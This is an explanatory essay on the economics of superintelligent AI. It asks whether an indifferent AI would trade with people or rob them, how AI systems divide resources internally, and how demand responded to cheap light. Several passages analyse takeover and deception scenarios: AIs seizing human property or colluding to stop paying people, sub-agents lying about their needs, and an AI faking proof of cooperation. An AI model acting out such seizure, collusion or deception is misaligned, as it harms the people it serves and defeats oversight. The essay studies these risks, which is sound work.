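If *κ* is 1,000 and people need a thousandth of the resources, *α* must be at least 0.61. If *κ* rises to a million and people still need a thousandth, *α* must be at least 0.999. If they now need only a millionth, it drops back to 0.61. (The exact values depend on the units, so only the direction means much.)

A little concern for people will therefore remain enough for the AI to leave them what they need only if the share of resources they need shrinks as fast as the AI's output grows. Mohseni doubts that it will, because technology reduces people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point. But that depends on why output grows. If the AI acquires more stars, the share that people need shrinks in proportion, and the AI doesn't have to care about them more than before. It does have to care more if it learns to do more with the same matter and energy, because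 it then gives up more output for each thing it leaves to people.

### What law, deterrence and rivals change

Even a system with no concern for people might trade with them if stealing would leave it worse off than buying. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a system trying to get zinc that people own. If a government can punish theft, and punishing it would harm people less than tolerating it, the threat of punishment is credible and the system buys the zinc.

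If the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move their production to a rival's territory. The system then has a reason to take only part of what they make. Without rivals, it still has a reason to leave them enough to keep producing, as a dictator might tax a country and not loot it. In both cases, it holds back if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *S* is what it gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* is the smaller amount it gets in each later year, *T* is what it gets each year if it holds back, and *δ* is the present value of one unit received a year from now. Suppose it could take 100 now and 40 a year afterwards, or 60 every year. It holds back if *δ* is at least two-thirds, and a machine that expects to last for millions of years would probably be that patient.

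Neither outcome is trade, because people get nothing for their zinc. Payment returns only in Thompson's last case, where a powerful system has just one chance to deal with people. If people make only what they need for themselves, the system can steal little from them, so a patient system pays them in advance to make more.

These results depend on the system getting less zinc after robbing people than it would by holding back. That may not be the case if the system can replace them. If its own machines could produce 90 a year once the people were gone, it would not accept 60, however patient it was.

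Salib and Goldstein want to make peace more profitable by giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their example, people and AIs each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. With enforceable contracts, they can make a long series of small deals, each worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

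Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But it could reverse the result. If each deal were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. Peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack only if the drop in value from each deal to the next is less than 0.06 per cent, which is plausible with a thousand deals a day but much less so with one a year.

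Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts, such as the finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trade see less conflict between the two groups today. This evidence is relevant while people and AIs need each other, but it comes from human groups, which can rarely replace one another easily. Most of a country's value is in its population and infrastructure, which an invader would take a long time to rebuild. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to offer.

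*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computers they need to exist. It argues that a violent takeover would be an inefficient strategy for an AI that had this security and shared the world with several other AIs. Mohseni replies to such proposals that somebody has to enforce the law. If people no longer have any power over AI, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint built into the AI itself.

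Mohseni also sets a limit on what people can get from an AI that doesn't care about them. The share of resources people need must be smaller than the share of its output that the AI would lose without their cooperation, plus the share they could destroy in a conflict. If it would lose 4 per cent without their work and they could destroy another 3 per cent, they can't keep a tenth of the resources. Deterrence also weakens as AI grows, because damage that destroys 3 per cent of one AI economy would destroy only 0.03 per cent of one a hundred times larger.

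Rival AIs might protect people by restraining each other, but they might also cooperate against people. In the forum discussion, one reader imagined AIs that produce everything while people live on income from property. The AIs would all gain by agreeing to stop paying, and the reader expected them to reach that agreement. Others thought that a system would lose more through conflict than through compromise, or that it might treat people well in case it later met a stronger civilisation that judged it by how it had treated its creators. AIs that rely on property law among themselves would have some reason not to weaken it, but they would not need the part that protects people.

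### Whether economics misleads here

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an economics education makes people worse at thinking about these questions. He says courses teach that trade is better than isolation, which distracts students from the possibility that killing people and taking their property is more profitable than either. He also objects to classing AI as capital, because that likens it to equipment such as a moulding machine, which would never try to run the world, whereas the AI he has in mind could found companies and make long-term plans of its own.

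An economics professor replied that this matched his experience with colleagues. Others thought Byrnes was blaming the wrong thing. Many academics outside economics also doubt that such AI will arrive soon, and one critic attributed the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do. Byrnes admitted that he might have overdone the sarcasm, but maintained that many economists had never considered the possibility of such AI.

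The same critic expected shortages of chips and electricity to limit the explosive growth that Byrnes predicts. Byrnes answered that AI would find ways around any shortage and needs no rare ingredients, since brains run on sugar, water and oxygen. This answers worries about particular materials well, but even common materials can already be in use elsewhere.

Byrnes's complaint applies more to introductory courses than to economics as a whole. Economics has tools for studying theft, including the earlier work on bandits and dictators that Thompson's model draws on. The mistake is to forget that the argument for trade benefiting both sides assumes neither can profitably rob the other.

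### Trade between superintelligent systems

Superintelligent systems of similar strength would find it much harder to rob each other than to rob people. *Comparative advantage and AI* argues that the usual barrier to trade is a lack of coordination rather than a difference in power, and superintelligent systems should be good at coordinating, though it is less clear what they could offer each other.

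Cheap energy wouldn't remove all of a superintelligent system's reasons to trade. Suppose energy is free, and each computer needs one unit of metal and one site for a radiator. One system has 90 units of metal and 10 sites, and another has 10 units of metal and 90 sites. Alone, each can build only 10 computers. If they swap 40 units of metal for 40 sites, each can build 50.

Conquest would give the winner enough resources for 100 computers, minus whatever the war destroyed. If each side had an even chance of winning and the war destroyed half of everything, an attack would yield 25 computers on average, so both sides would prefer to trade. A system with a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed only a tenth would average about 89, so it would do better to attack.

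Matter might be the main physical good traded, and whoever controlled the Sun would have plenty to sell. Cheap energy would help this trade by making transport less expensive. A kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, about half a per cent of the energy equivalent of its mass. At that speed, it would still take more than 40 years to reach the nearest other star.

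Information travels faster than physical goods. Each system could probably work out the laws of physics for itself, but it might trade for the result of an enormous computation or for observations from a place it couldn't reach. The seller would have to be careful about what it revealed before the trade, because a buyer that has seen the information no longer needs to trade for it.

Systems with different goals could also exchange promises. Two neighbouring systems might agree on a border so that both could use fewer resources for defence. A system that wanted to preserve the Earth could offer a distant star to a rival that cared only about the amount of matter it controlled, in return for leaving the Earth alone. Such promises would be hard to enforce between stars because news of a breach would take years to arrive.

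Systems with the same goals and similar holdings would have less to trade and might merge. The merged system would then decide internally where to put the metal.

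## Whether the parts of one system must compete for resources

A merged system would have fewer outsiders to trade with, but its many parts would still need energy, matter and computing time. Some sceptics conclude that the parts would compete for these much as companies do now. In 2007, Omohundro proposed a principle about how any efficient system would divide its resources, which at first seems to support the sceptics.

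### The resource balance principle

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, asks how large the heart and lungs should be in a human body. A bigger heart pumps more blood and bigger lungs take in more air, but room in the chest is limited, so each takes space from the other. If a little more space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, a designer should move space from the lungs to the heart until the two gains are equal. Omohundro calls this the *resource balance principle*.

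The same reasoning works for any number of subsystems. Let *U*₁(*x*₁) be what subsystem 1 contributes to the system's goal when it gets *x*₁ units of a resource, and let *U*₁′ be the gain from one more unit. If *U*₁′ is larger than *U*₂′, moving a small amount *ε* from subsystem 2 to subsystem 1 raises the total by about *ε*(*U*₁′ − *U*₂′). A plan that leaves room for such an improvement isn't the best one, so in the best plan

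*U*₁′(*x*₁) = *U*₂′(*x*₂) = *U*₃′(*x*₃) = …

and this common value is the resource's shadow price.

Suppose a system has to divide 100 units of computing time between an archive and a laboratory. The archive contributes 10√*x* to the system's goal if it gets *x* units, and the laboratory contributes 20√*y* if it gets *y* units. One more unit is worth about 5/√*x* in the archive and 10/√*y* in the laboratory. Setting these equal gives *y* = 4*x*, so the archive should get 20 units and the laboratory 80.

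| Archive and laboratory | Gain from one more unit in the archive | Gain from one more unit in the laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 212.1 |
| 35 and 65 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 220.4 |
| 20 and 80 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 223.6 |
| 5 and 95 | 2.24 | 1.03 | 217.3 |

At an even split, the system could gain about 0.7 by moving one unit from the archive to the laboratory. With 20 units in the archive and 80 in the laboratory, it can't gain by moving any, and the shadow price is 1.12.

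If the system has 100 million units, the best split is still one to four, with 20 million for the archive and 80 million for the laboratory. The shadow price falls a thousandfold, to about 0.0011, but stays above zero because both parts can always benefit from more computing time. If each could use only a thousand units, almost all the time would sit idle and the shadow price would be zero. The gain from an extra unit would still be equal in the two parts, but only because it would be zero in both.

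The rule has exceptions. A subsystem should get nothing if even its first unit would do less good than the last unit elsewhere. The rule can also fail when returns increase, as with a bridge that is useless until it reaches the far bank. If two parts shared 100 units and contributed *x*² and *y*², an even split would make their marginal gains equal but produce the lowest possible total, 5,000. Giving all 100 units to either part would produce 10,000.

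The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), describes the principle as universal and applies it widely. An AI would use it to decide how much hardware to give to memory and how much to processing, which memories to keep, and which concepts deserve words of their own. It would store a lesson learned from meeting a tiger in full detail, compress a less useful memory, and delete one that will never help again. Omohundro later applied the principle to choosing which mathematical theorems deserve effort.

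### Why equal gains don't imply competition

The archive and the laboratory both contribute to one total, and the planner looks for the division of resources that makes it largest. The derivation does not require either part to have goals of its own. Similarly, the heart and lungs can share the space in a chest without having competing goals. Parts of living bodies do sometimes conflict, but this principle gives no reason to expect it. With a single goal and full information, the planner can calculate how to divide resources without the parts competing for them.

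Suppose instead that one AI runs the archive, another runs the laboratory, and each cares only about its own output. Each now wants all 100 units of computing time. The planner knows that each AI's output is a multiple of the square root of its computing time, but has to ask each AI for its multiplier, which is really 10 for the archive and 20 for the laboratory. If the archive's AI also claims 20, the planner splits the time evenly. The archive's output rises from 44.7 to 70.7, the laboratory's falls from 178.9 to 141.4, and the total falls from 223.6 to 212.1. The laboratory's AI can win back its 80 units by claiming 40, but then the planner can't trust what either AI reports.

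Having more resources doesn't remove the incentive to lie. With 100 million units, the same lie would raise the archive's output by about 26,000 instead of 26. The incentive would disappear if the AIs had all the resources they could use. It would also disappear if they shared the goal of raising total output, because lying would lower the total.

The resource balance principle therefore shows that a system has to allocate whatever is scarce, but not that its parts must compete. Competition also requires the parts to be sub-agents with different objectives.

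### The case for unity

One writer on an AI safety forum argues that economists who imagine AIs trading with each other are mistaken. Economics studies how separate minds coordinate when they can't share their thoughts directly, learn slowly, and lose much of what they know when they teach it. AIs might have none of these difficulties, since they could copy what they learned directly into each other, and split and merge as needed. The writer thinks a general AI would have no more reason to trade with itself than the two halves of a brain have to trade with each other.

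This is a good argument against assuming that a superintelligent system would contain a market, but not against allocation, because the writer's unified mind still shares out its resources optimally among its subsystems, as the resource balance principle describes.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company on these lines in *What fully automated firms will look like*. A central AI keeps making specialised copies of itself and absorbing what they learn. The copies don't pursue their own interests at the company's expense, as human employees sometimes do. Patel cites Ronald Coase, the economist who argued that companies exist because organising work internally can cost less than arranging each job on the open market. If AI makes internal organisation much cheaper, companies should grow much larger. But computing time is still scarce in Patel's company. The central AI, with five minutes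 left in the data centre, has to decide which strategies to examine. (Patel is only 25 per cent sure that such companies will look roughly like this.)

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, extends this idea in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Companies stop growing at some size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's goals, most of that cost would disappear, and Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run an entire economy. A country might nationalise everything and put one AI in charge, and countries that refused might be unable to keep up.

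Dai's unified company would still use prices internally. Suppose a component costs 2 to make, and a monopoly supplier charges 5 because most customers will pay it. A manufacturer that values the component at 4 won't buy it. If the two companies merge, the supplying division can charge the manufacturing division 2, and the company gains 2 on every component. These internal prices record what things cost, and neither division has to profit from them.

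### Hayek's knowledge problem

An economy run by one AI is close to what socialist economists proposed in the 1930s. Ludwig von Mises had argued that planners couldn't allocate machines and materials sensibly because, without private owners trading them, there would be no market prices to show what they were worth. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself.

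Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted part of this answer. If one mind knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, he wrote, the problem of finding their best use would be "purely one of logic". His solution was much the same as Omohundro's, that the rate at which one resource can replace another must be the same in every use. But he objected that no single mind ever has all this information.

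Hayek argued that much of what matters in an economy is knowledge of particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle. Statistics can't convey such knowledge to a central board, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in location or quality. He also thought that economic problems arise only when something changes, so a plan soon goes out of date.

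Prices let people use each other's knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises and users everywhere use less of it. They don't need to know why the price rose.

The archive and the laboratory could use a price in the same way. Suppose the planner announces that computing time costs 1 per unit and asks each to take units as long as one more is worth at least that. The archive takes 25 and the laboratory 100, which is more than the 100 available. At a price of 1.25 they take 16 and 64, which leaves 20 units idle. After a few more tries the planner reaches 1.12, where they take 20 and 80. This is the best plan, and the planner has found it without knowing either formula.

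But the price works here only because both parts aim to maximize the total. The archive stops at 20 units because the next one would do more good elsewhere. An AI that aimed only to maximize the archive's output would ignore the announced price and take everything, unless it had to pay for each unit out of a limited budget. Engineers have built markets with budgets inside computer systems, but a system whose parts shared one goal could allocate resources using the price alone.

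Hayek expected even a single mind to need numbers that work like prices. When something small changed, it would not re-examine every connection between its means and its ends. It would give each scarce resource a number that summed up the resource's importance to the whole plan, and adjust quantities one at a time. A superintelligent system would probably have such numbers for the same reason, but it wouldn't necessarily have buyers and sellers.

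### Whether AI removes the knowledge problem

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can collect and by letting the headquarters process far more of that data.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. All three decide how much effort to put in before they divide the proceeds, and people work harder when they expect to keep more of what their work produces. Let *λ* be the factor by which running the cafés jointly multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and let *α* be the share of its ordinary value that the manager could still get without the headquarters. Central ownership gives the managers the benefit of *λ*. Local ownership gives them something to fall back on if negotiations fail, and the rule for dividing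 the proceeds gives this fallback three times as much weight. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more if

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If a manager could get 40 per cent of the value alone, joint running has to make effort more than 2.2 times as productive.

The result reverses if only the manager can hold the local knowledge. An oven is then useless to the headquarters without the manager, who knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If the headquarters owns the oven, the manager works less and the headquarters works no harder. This is Hayek's argument in terms of incentives, and it no longer applies if AI can learn what the manager knows.

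Processing capacity comes in when there are many cafés. If there are *N* and the headquarters can keep track of only *K*, the condition (for similar managers) becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With 100 cafés and *α* = 0.2, *λ* must be above 6 if headquarters can follow 20 cafés, but only above 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retail. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent today. This fits the model, but retailers can grow for many other reasons, such as cheaper imports and mergers.

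Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge could also move the other way. He points out that a franchise's headquarters often holds the knowledge that is hardest to write down, about marketing and supply chains, while the local shop follows a manual. If AI gave the shop's owner that expertise, the owner might not need the headquarters.

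Neither side's model fits a single superintelligent system very well. The managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model need a fallback because they look after their own interests. But a part that shared the system's goal would work just as hard without one. The system would still have to choose where to make each decision. If knowledge can be copied in both directions, a distant part could have most of the centre's knowledge and make the choice the centre would have made. Decisions could then be very decentralised without any competition.

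Some people still think Hayek's argument applies fully to AI. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, says that central planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and hard to put into words, and that greater intelligence doesn't change this. In *Markets and Machines*, Boettke and Giguère also argue that AI can't close the information gaps that limit planning or replace the process by which markets discover things. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could plan today's human economy, where knowledge is spread across billions of people. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a system could plan work done by its own sensors and machines, because it could design them to report what they observed.

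### Delay, limited memory and the cost of planning

Even if every part reported honestly, a very large system couldn't gather all its information in one place at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention landers and rovers on Mars, which must act on their own because signals take several minutes to reach them. A message would take nearly half an hour to cross the shell around the Sun described earlier. Two distant parts with the same goal might each notice the same idle gigawatt and start using it. Together they would overload the supply, even though their shared goal meant they weren't competing. Fixed shares would prevent this, but some power would go unused whenever a part needed less than its share.

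Memory is another limit. Today's language models can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called the context, so one copy can pass its experience to another only until the receiver's context is full. Training the model on the new material avoids this limit but may make it forget older material. Some people who replied to the argument for unity therefore expect many specialised copies, each with the background for its own job. The writer answered that most jobs need little special background, since people usually become competent within a few years, and that a short summary would often be enough. The disagreement affects how alike the copies would be, but copies with very different knowledge could still want the same outcome, as a plumber and a physicist can.

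Working out the best plan also takes computing time. Solving *n* simultaneous equations by the standard method takes on the order of *n*³ steps. If a system grew tenfold, with ten times as many quantities to plan and ten times as much computing power, a complete plan would take a thousand times as many steps and a hundred times as long. Real planning problems are easier, because most activities use only a few inputs and finding a nearly optimal plan takes much less computing than finding a perfect one. Still, a system should stop refining its plan once it would gain more by spending the next hour on something else, which is the resource balance principle applied to planning itself.

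If the parts are intelligent, a central planner with 1 per cent of the system's computing power can't repeat all the thinking that the other 99 per cent does. It has to rely on summaries of the parts' conclusions, which means trusting the parts to be honest and competent.

Cheap energy would help with much of this, since a system could build more processors and send more messages. But it wouldn't make messages faster, and a larger system would have more to plan. These limits are reasons for a system to let its parts make their own decisions, and perhaps to coordinate them with prices, but they don't give the parts different goals.

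### Learning what people want without prices

A system that served people would also need to know what they wanted, and prices now supply some of that information. The forum user who was baffled by talk of an economy of superintelligences thought the system could learn this without prices, by having many copies of itself talk to people, letting them enter their wishes into a computer at any time, or scanning the minds of those who consented.

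These methods could collect far more detail than a supermarket till. A sale shows only that someone who bought a loaf preferred it to anything else the money would buy, while a conversation can reveal that the person wanted something different and couldn't find it. Prices also reflect rich people's wishes more than poor people's, and a system that asked people what they wanted could avoid that.

But a price makes people give something up. If ten houses by a lake were available to a thousand families, most would say they wanted one, but far fewer would if it meant a smaller garden or a longer journey to work. Even the value of water depends on what else people could have instead, so a list of basic human needs isn't enough. The system would have to ask about trade-offs, and people might exaggerate, as the archive's AI did. Mind scans might detect this, and the system could also offer people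 choices between packages without using money.

A system that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would still have to allocate the ten houses. If thirty families wanted them equally, it would need a rule for choosing among the families, such as a lottery or a waiting list. The user accepted that some wishes would go unmet, and expected a well-meaning superintelligence to choose well between them. The families would be competing for the houses even if the system had no internal conflict.

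Patel argues that a company's internal plan needs an outside measure of success. Profits and losses provide one today, though a company that grows too large may lose track of it. A paperclip maker could count its paperclips, but a system meant to serve people has no such simple count, and its parts might come to use different measures of how well people were doing. The parts would then have different goals in practice, even if their designers had given them the same instruction.

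### Whether the parts would share a goal

Whether a large system's parts compete depends mainly on whether their goals agree. AIs that started with different goals might still become one system. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AIs that trade, which have to keep bargaining and enforcing agreements, with AIs that merge by building a new AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. When companies merge, the managers and employees still have their own interests, so the company has to keep paying to monitor them. Merging AIs would need to check only once, while building the new AI, that it had the agreed goal. Dai suggests that whole societies of AIs might merge into one for this reason.

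The weights determine how the merged AI divides resources. Suppose one AI cares about the archive in the earlier example and the other about the laboratory. If the merged AI gives both goals equal weight, it splits the 100 units 20 to 80. If it gives the archive's goal twice the weight of the laboratory's, it splits them 50 to 50. The two AIs therefore still compete, but they do so over the weights before they merge. Afterwards, the merged AI only has to calculate the split. Agreeing on weights could be hard, because nobody has found a generally accepted way to choose a fair bargain or to tell a hard bargain from extortion.

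Checking the new AI may also be harder than Dai's proposal suggests. In forum discussions, one participant suggested that the two AIs could build the new one at a site they both monitored, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut themselves down. Another worried that an AI clever enough to prove it would cooperate would also be clever enough to fake the proof. Dai also describes a version for minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals, in which a trusted third party confirms that each has done so. This process might stop once only two large groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

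In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concludes that AIs that merged would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people couldn't count on those laws to protect them. Dai also concludes that an AI that lets a person shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, which would put the more controllable AI at a disadvantage. Others expect coordination to improve gradually. Present-day AIs can't merge in this sense, and there may be a long period in which they cooperate well in some ways and badly in others.

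Copying a system may be an easier way to get parts with the same goal, but whether it works depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal of Omohundro's chess robot is for all its copies together to win as many games as possible, they have no reason to compete for computing time. If the goal is to win as many games as possible itself, each copy needs the time for its own games, so their objectives conflict even though their programs are identical.

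Copies might also distrust each other. Omohundro expects each copy to protect itself even when others could carry on the work, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. A copy that kept some energy in reserve in case the others' goals changed would leave less for their work, even while they all still had the same goal.

In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo explains how training could determine whether a system's parts compete. Developers can train all the modules of one AI together on a single objective, so that each module changes to improve the overall result. They can also train many complete AIs individually and have them work together. These AIs cooperate if their incentives favour it, but each may have large-scale goals of its own. Retraining such a group for a new goal is difficult because developers can't easily tell which member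 deserves credit for a joint success. An AI that starts learning a useful skill may also get in the others' way at first, so the group's reward drops and the AI learns to stop.

Ngo thinks that a group whose members have different goals would probably pursue any one goal less single-mindedly than a unified AI, but that competition among the members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour. Developers have commercial reasons to run many copies, so such a group is at least as plausible a route to a superintelligent system as a single mind. The members' goals would depend on choices that nobody has made yet.

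### Gans's model of an AI that fears its own offspring

If sub-agents with different goals are dangerous, a superintelligent system may avoid creating them. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, formalizes this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), which examines whether an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would take over the world.

He starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People have strengths from 0 to 1. An AI stronger than all of them takes everything if it still has a use for the last unit. Otherwise, it leaves some resources for people.

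Gans next lets the AI use resources to become stronger. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources in all, spread evenly over the strength scale, and reaching strength *y* uses up 40*y*² units. Each increase in strength then gains the AI more than it uses up, so the AI goes to the maximum strength of 1, takes all 100 units and keeps 60 after using 40. If reaching strength *y* uses up 100*y*² units instead, the AI does best to stop at 0.5, where it uses 25 units to take 50 from the weaker half of humanity and leaves the stronger half alone.

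Gans then assumes that an AI can no longer improve itself directly, but only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI now faces the same problem its human makers faced. The new AI would have a different goal, would want more resources than it started with, and would become stronger than the paperclip AI. It would take everything the paperclip AI had, and paperclip production would end, so the paperclip AI leaves it switched off.

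The paperclip AI would still switch on an AI that did research, because it could withhold resources from an assistant without power. Like the paperclip AI, and for the same reason, the research AI wouldn't switch on a power-seeking AI. Gans concludes that such AIs would get resources only through voluntary trade, and so couldn't make people worse off. That doesn't follow, because an AI that outbid a tenant for land would harm the tenant without taking anything by force.

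Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could get round the result by giving its offspring the goal of seizing resources and handing them over. He answers that the offspring could never be certain its job was done, so it would stay switched on and keep gathering power in case someone needed it again. Bostrom's AI keeps recounting its 32 paperclips for the same reason. In both cases, even a slight preference for stopping could outweigh that doubt.

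A larger omission is that the model starts with only one AI. If there were several, one that refused to create powerful assistants might lose everything to a rival that took the risk and was lucky.

The result depends above all on the assumption that an AI can improve only through assistants with different goals. Gans acknowledges that an AI would go back to seizing everything if it could become more capable and keep its original goal, and he doesn't claim to know whether it could. Dai's argument for merging assumes that AIs can build a successor with exactly the goal they intended. An AI with that ability could fill a whole solar system with parts that never competed, while one without it would have to choose between weak assistants that could do less for it and strong ones that might take its resources.

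## What happened when light, electricity and computing became cheap

Even a system whose parts never competed would be short of energy if it kept finding new uses for it. Several things that people once used sparingly have become hundreds or thousands of times cheaper, and their history gives some idea of how demand responds. Light is the best-documented case.

### Light

The economist William Nordhaus wanted to track the price of light itself, because comparing the prices of candles and bulbs doesn't show how much light people get for their money. In the mid-1990s he burned 9 kilograms of wood in an open fire, which lasted three hours, and measured its glow with a light meter. He then filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil. An eggcupful burned all day, more brightly and steadily than the wood.

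The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives his results in hours of work. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood produce 1,000 lumen-hours of light, as much as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By 1900, the pay for 60 hours' work bought 10 days of continuous light from an electric bulb. By 1990 it bought 10 years, and a couple of years later, with compact fluorescent bulbs, it bought 52 years, about 500,000 times as much light as the wood fire gave for the same work.

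To see how people responded, we also need to know how much light they used. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, reconstructed the price and use of light in Britain over three centuries. They took candle prices from the records of institutions such as Eton College and the Navy, and later fuel prices from gas companies and government papers. They used the efficiency of each kind of lamp to convert fuel prices into a price of light, but couldn't find enough data to include the price of the lamps themselves. The table gives their figures in pounds at 2000 prices. The last two columns come from multiplying price by use and dividing by average income.

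| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Use per person (thousand lumen-hours a year) | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | 1.3 | £19 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1.1 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000 | £33 | 0.2% |

In the nineteenth century, the price fell 32-fold and spending per person rose sevenfold. In the twentieth, the price fell 100-fold and spending halved. By Song's test of total spending, light spent a century becoming less abundant while it became much cheaper. (Use in 2000 was equivalent to about two 60-watt bulbs per person, burning day and night.)

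People also became richer over this period, so the fall in price can't explain all of the increase. Fouquet and Pearson separated the two effects by estimating them over successive 50-year periods and averaging the results. The *price elasticity* of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. It was about 1.2 until the 1840s, rose to 1.7 in the 1860s, and has been below 1 since about 1900. Income had a stronger effect at its peak. In the 1890s, a 10 per cent rise in income led to about 35 per cent more light, compared with about 3 per cent more at the end of the twentieth century.

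Their explanation is that a little light only helps people finish their chores, while good light lets them work, study and meet friends after dark. Demand therefore grew fastest when light was making new activities possible, and its growth slowed once those activities were routine.

The elasticities are rough. For some periods between about 1850 and 1870, the method implied that richer people used far less light. Fouquet and Pearson couldn't explain this result and left it out. The 2012 paper estimates that total use rose 40,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, but *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) put the rise at 25,000-fold. The rise and fall in spending is more certain than the elasticities or the totals, because it doesn't depend on separating the effects of price and income and is too large for errors of this size to explain.

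### Jevons and the rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines would not save coal. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption. An engine that needs less coal makes its work cheaper, so people use engines for more work.

Economists now call this the *rebound effect*, the share of an expected energy saving that disappears because people use more. With a rebound of 20 per cent, people get 80 per cent of the expected saving. If the rebound is above 100 per cent, they use more energy than before, which economists call *backfire*.

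The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity. If energy is the whole cost of light, doubling the efficiency of lamps halves the price of light. With an elasticity of 0.5, people then use 41 per cent more light, and energy use falls by 29 per cent instead of 50. With an elasticity of 1, they use twice as much light and the same amount of energy. With an elasticity of 1.7, as in the 1860s, they use more than three times as much light and 62 per cent more energy.

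Fouquet and Pearson list several other estimates for lighting, which the table sets beside their own.

| Case | Rebound |
|---|---|
| Household lighting, from a review published in 2000 | 5–20% |
| British lighting, twentieth century | 50–70% |
| Poor rural households in India, 1990s | 50–200% |
| British lighting, nineteenth century | 120–170% at most dates |

Rebound is therefore largest where people have little of something and many uses for more. Jevons was probably right about some things in his own time, but wrong to treat backfire as a general rule. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom* concludes that greater efficiency saved energy in the long run, though less than one might expect.

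People still ended up using much more energy for lighting. According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, a kilowatt-hour produced about 30 lumen-hours in Britain in 1700 and 25,000 in 2000. Dividing Fouquet and Pearson's figures for light use by these efficiencies gives about 40 kilowatt-hours per person a year in the early eighteenth century and 520 in 2000. Lighting became about 800 times as efficient, but energy use per person for lighting rose to 13 times its earlier level. Much of that increase came from higher incomes.

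### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known forecast of nearly free energy came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 he told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Some in the nuclear industry later said he had meant fusion, which the commission was researching in secret, rather than the fission used in nuclear power stations.

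In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, reports that he found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this defence. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors). He replied that his children and grandchildren would have power too cheap to meter, just as water already was, and that he hoped to live to see it. A year later he described fusion as a very long-range prospect. Strauss did say he was speaking for himself and not for the Atomic Energy Commission.

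Electricity companies disliked the phrase "too cheap to meter" from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel had been free, customers would still have paid for power stations, wires and staff. More than seventy years later, homes still have electricity meters, and the main expense of nuclear power is building the plants.

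Strauss's comparison with water depends on limited demand, as Tomas Pueyo's does. A household without a water meter usually pays a fixed charge for the pipes and pumps, and nothing for an extra litre. If households used much more water as a result, the supplier would have to build more reservoirs or start charging by the litre.

### Spending on computing

AI companies usually charge for language models by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to the technology investor Tunguz, token prices have fallen tenfold a year for three years, or a thousandfold in all. This figure is rough and depends on which models one compares, but even a much slower fall would be far faster than the fall in the price of light, which averaged about 4 per cent a year between 1800 and 2000.

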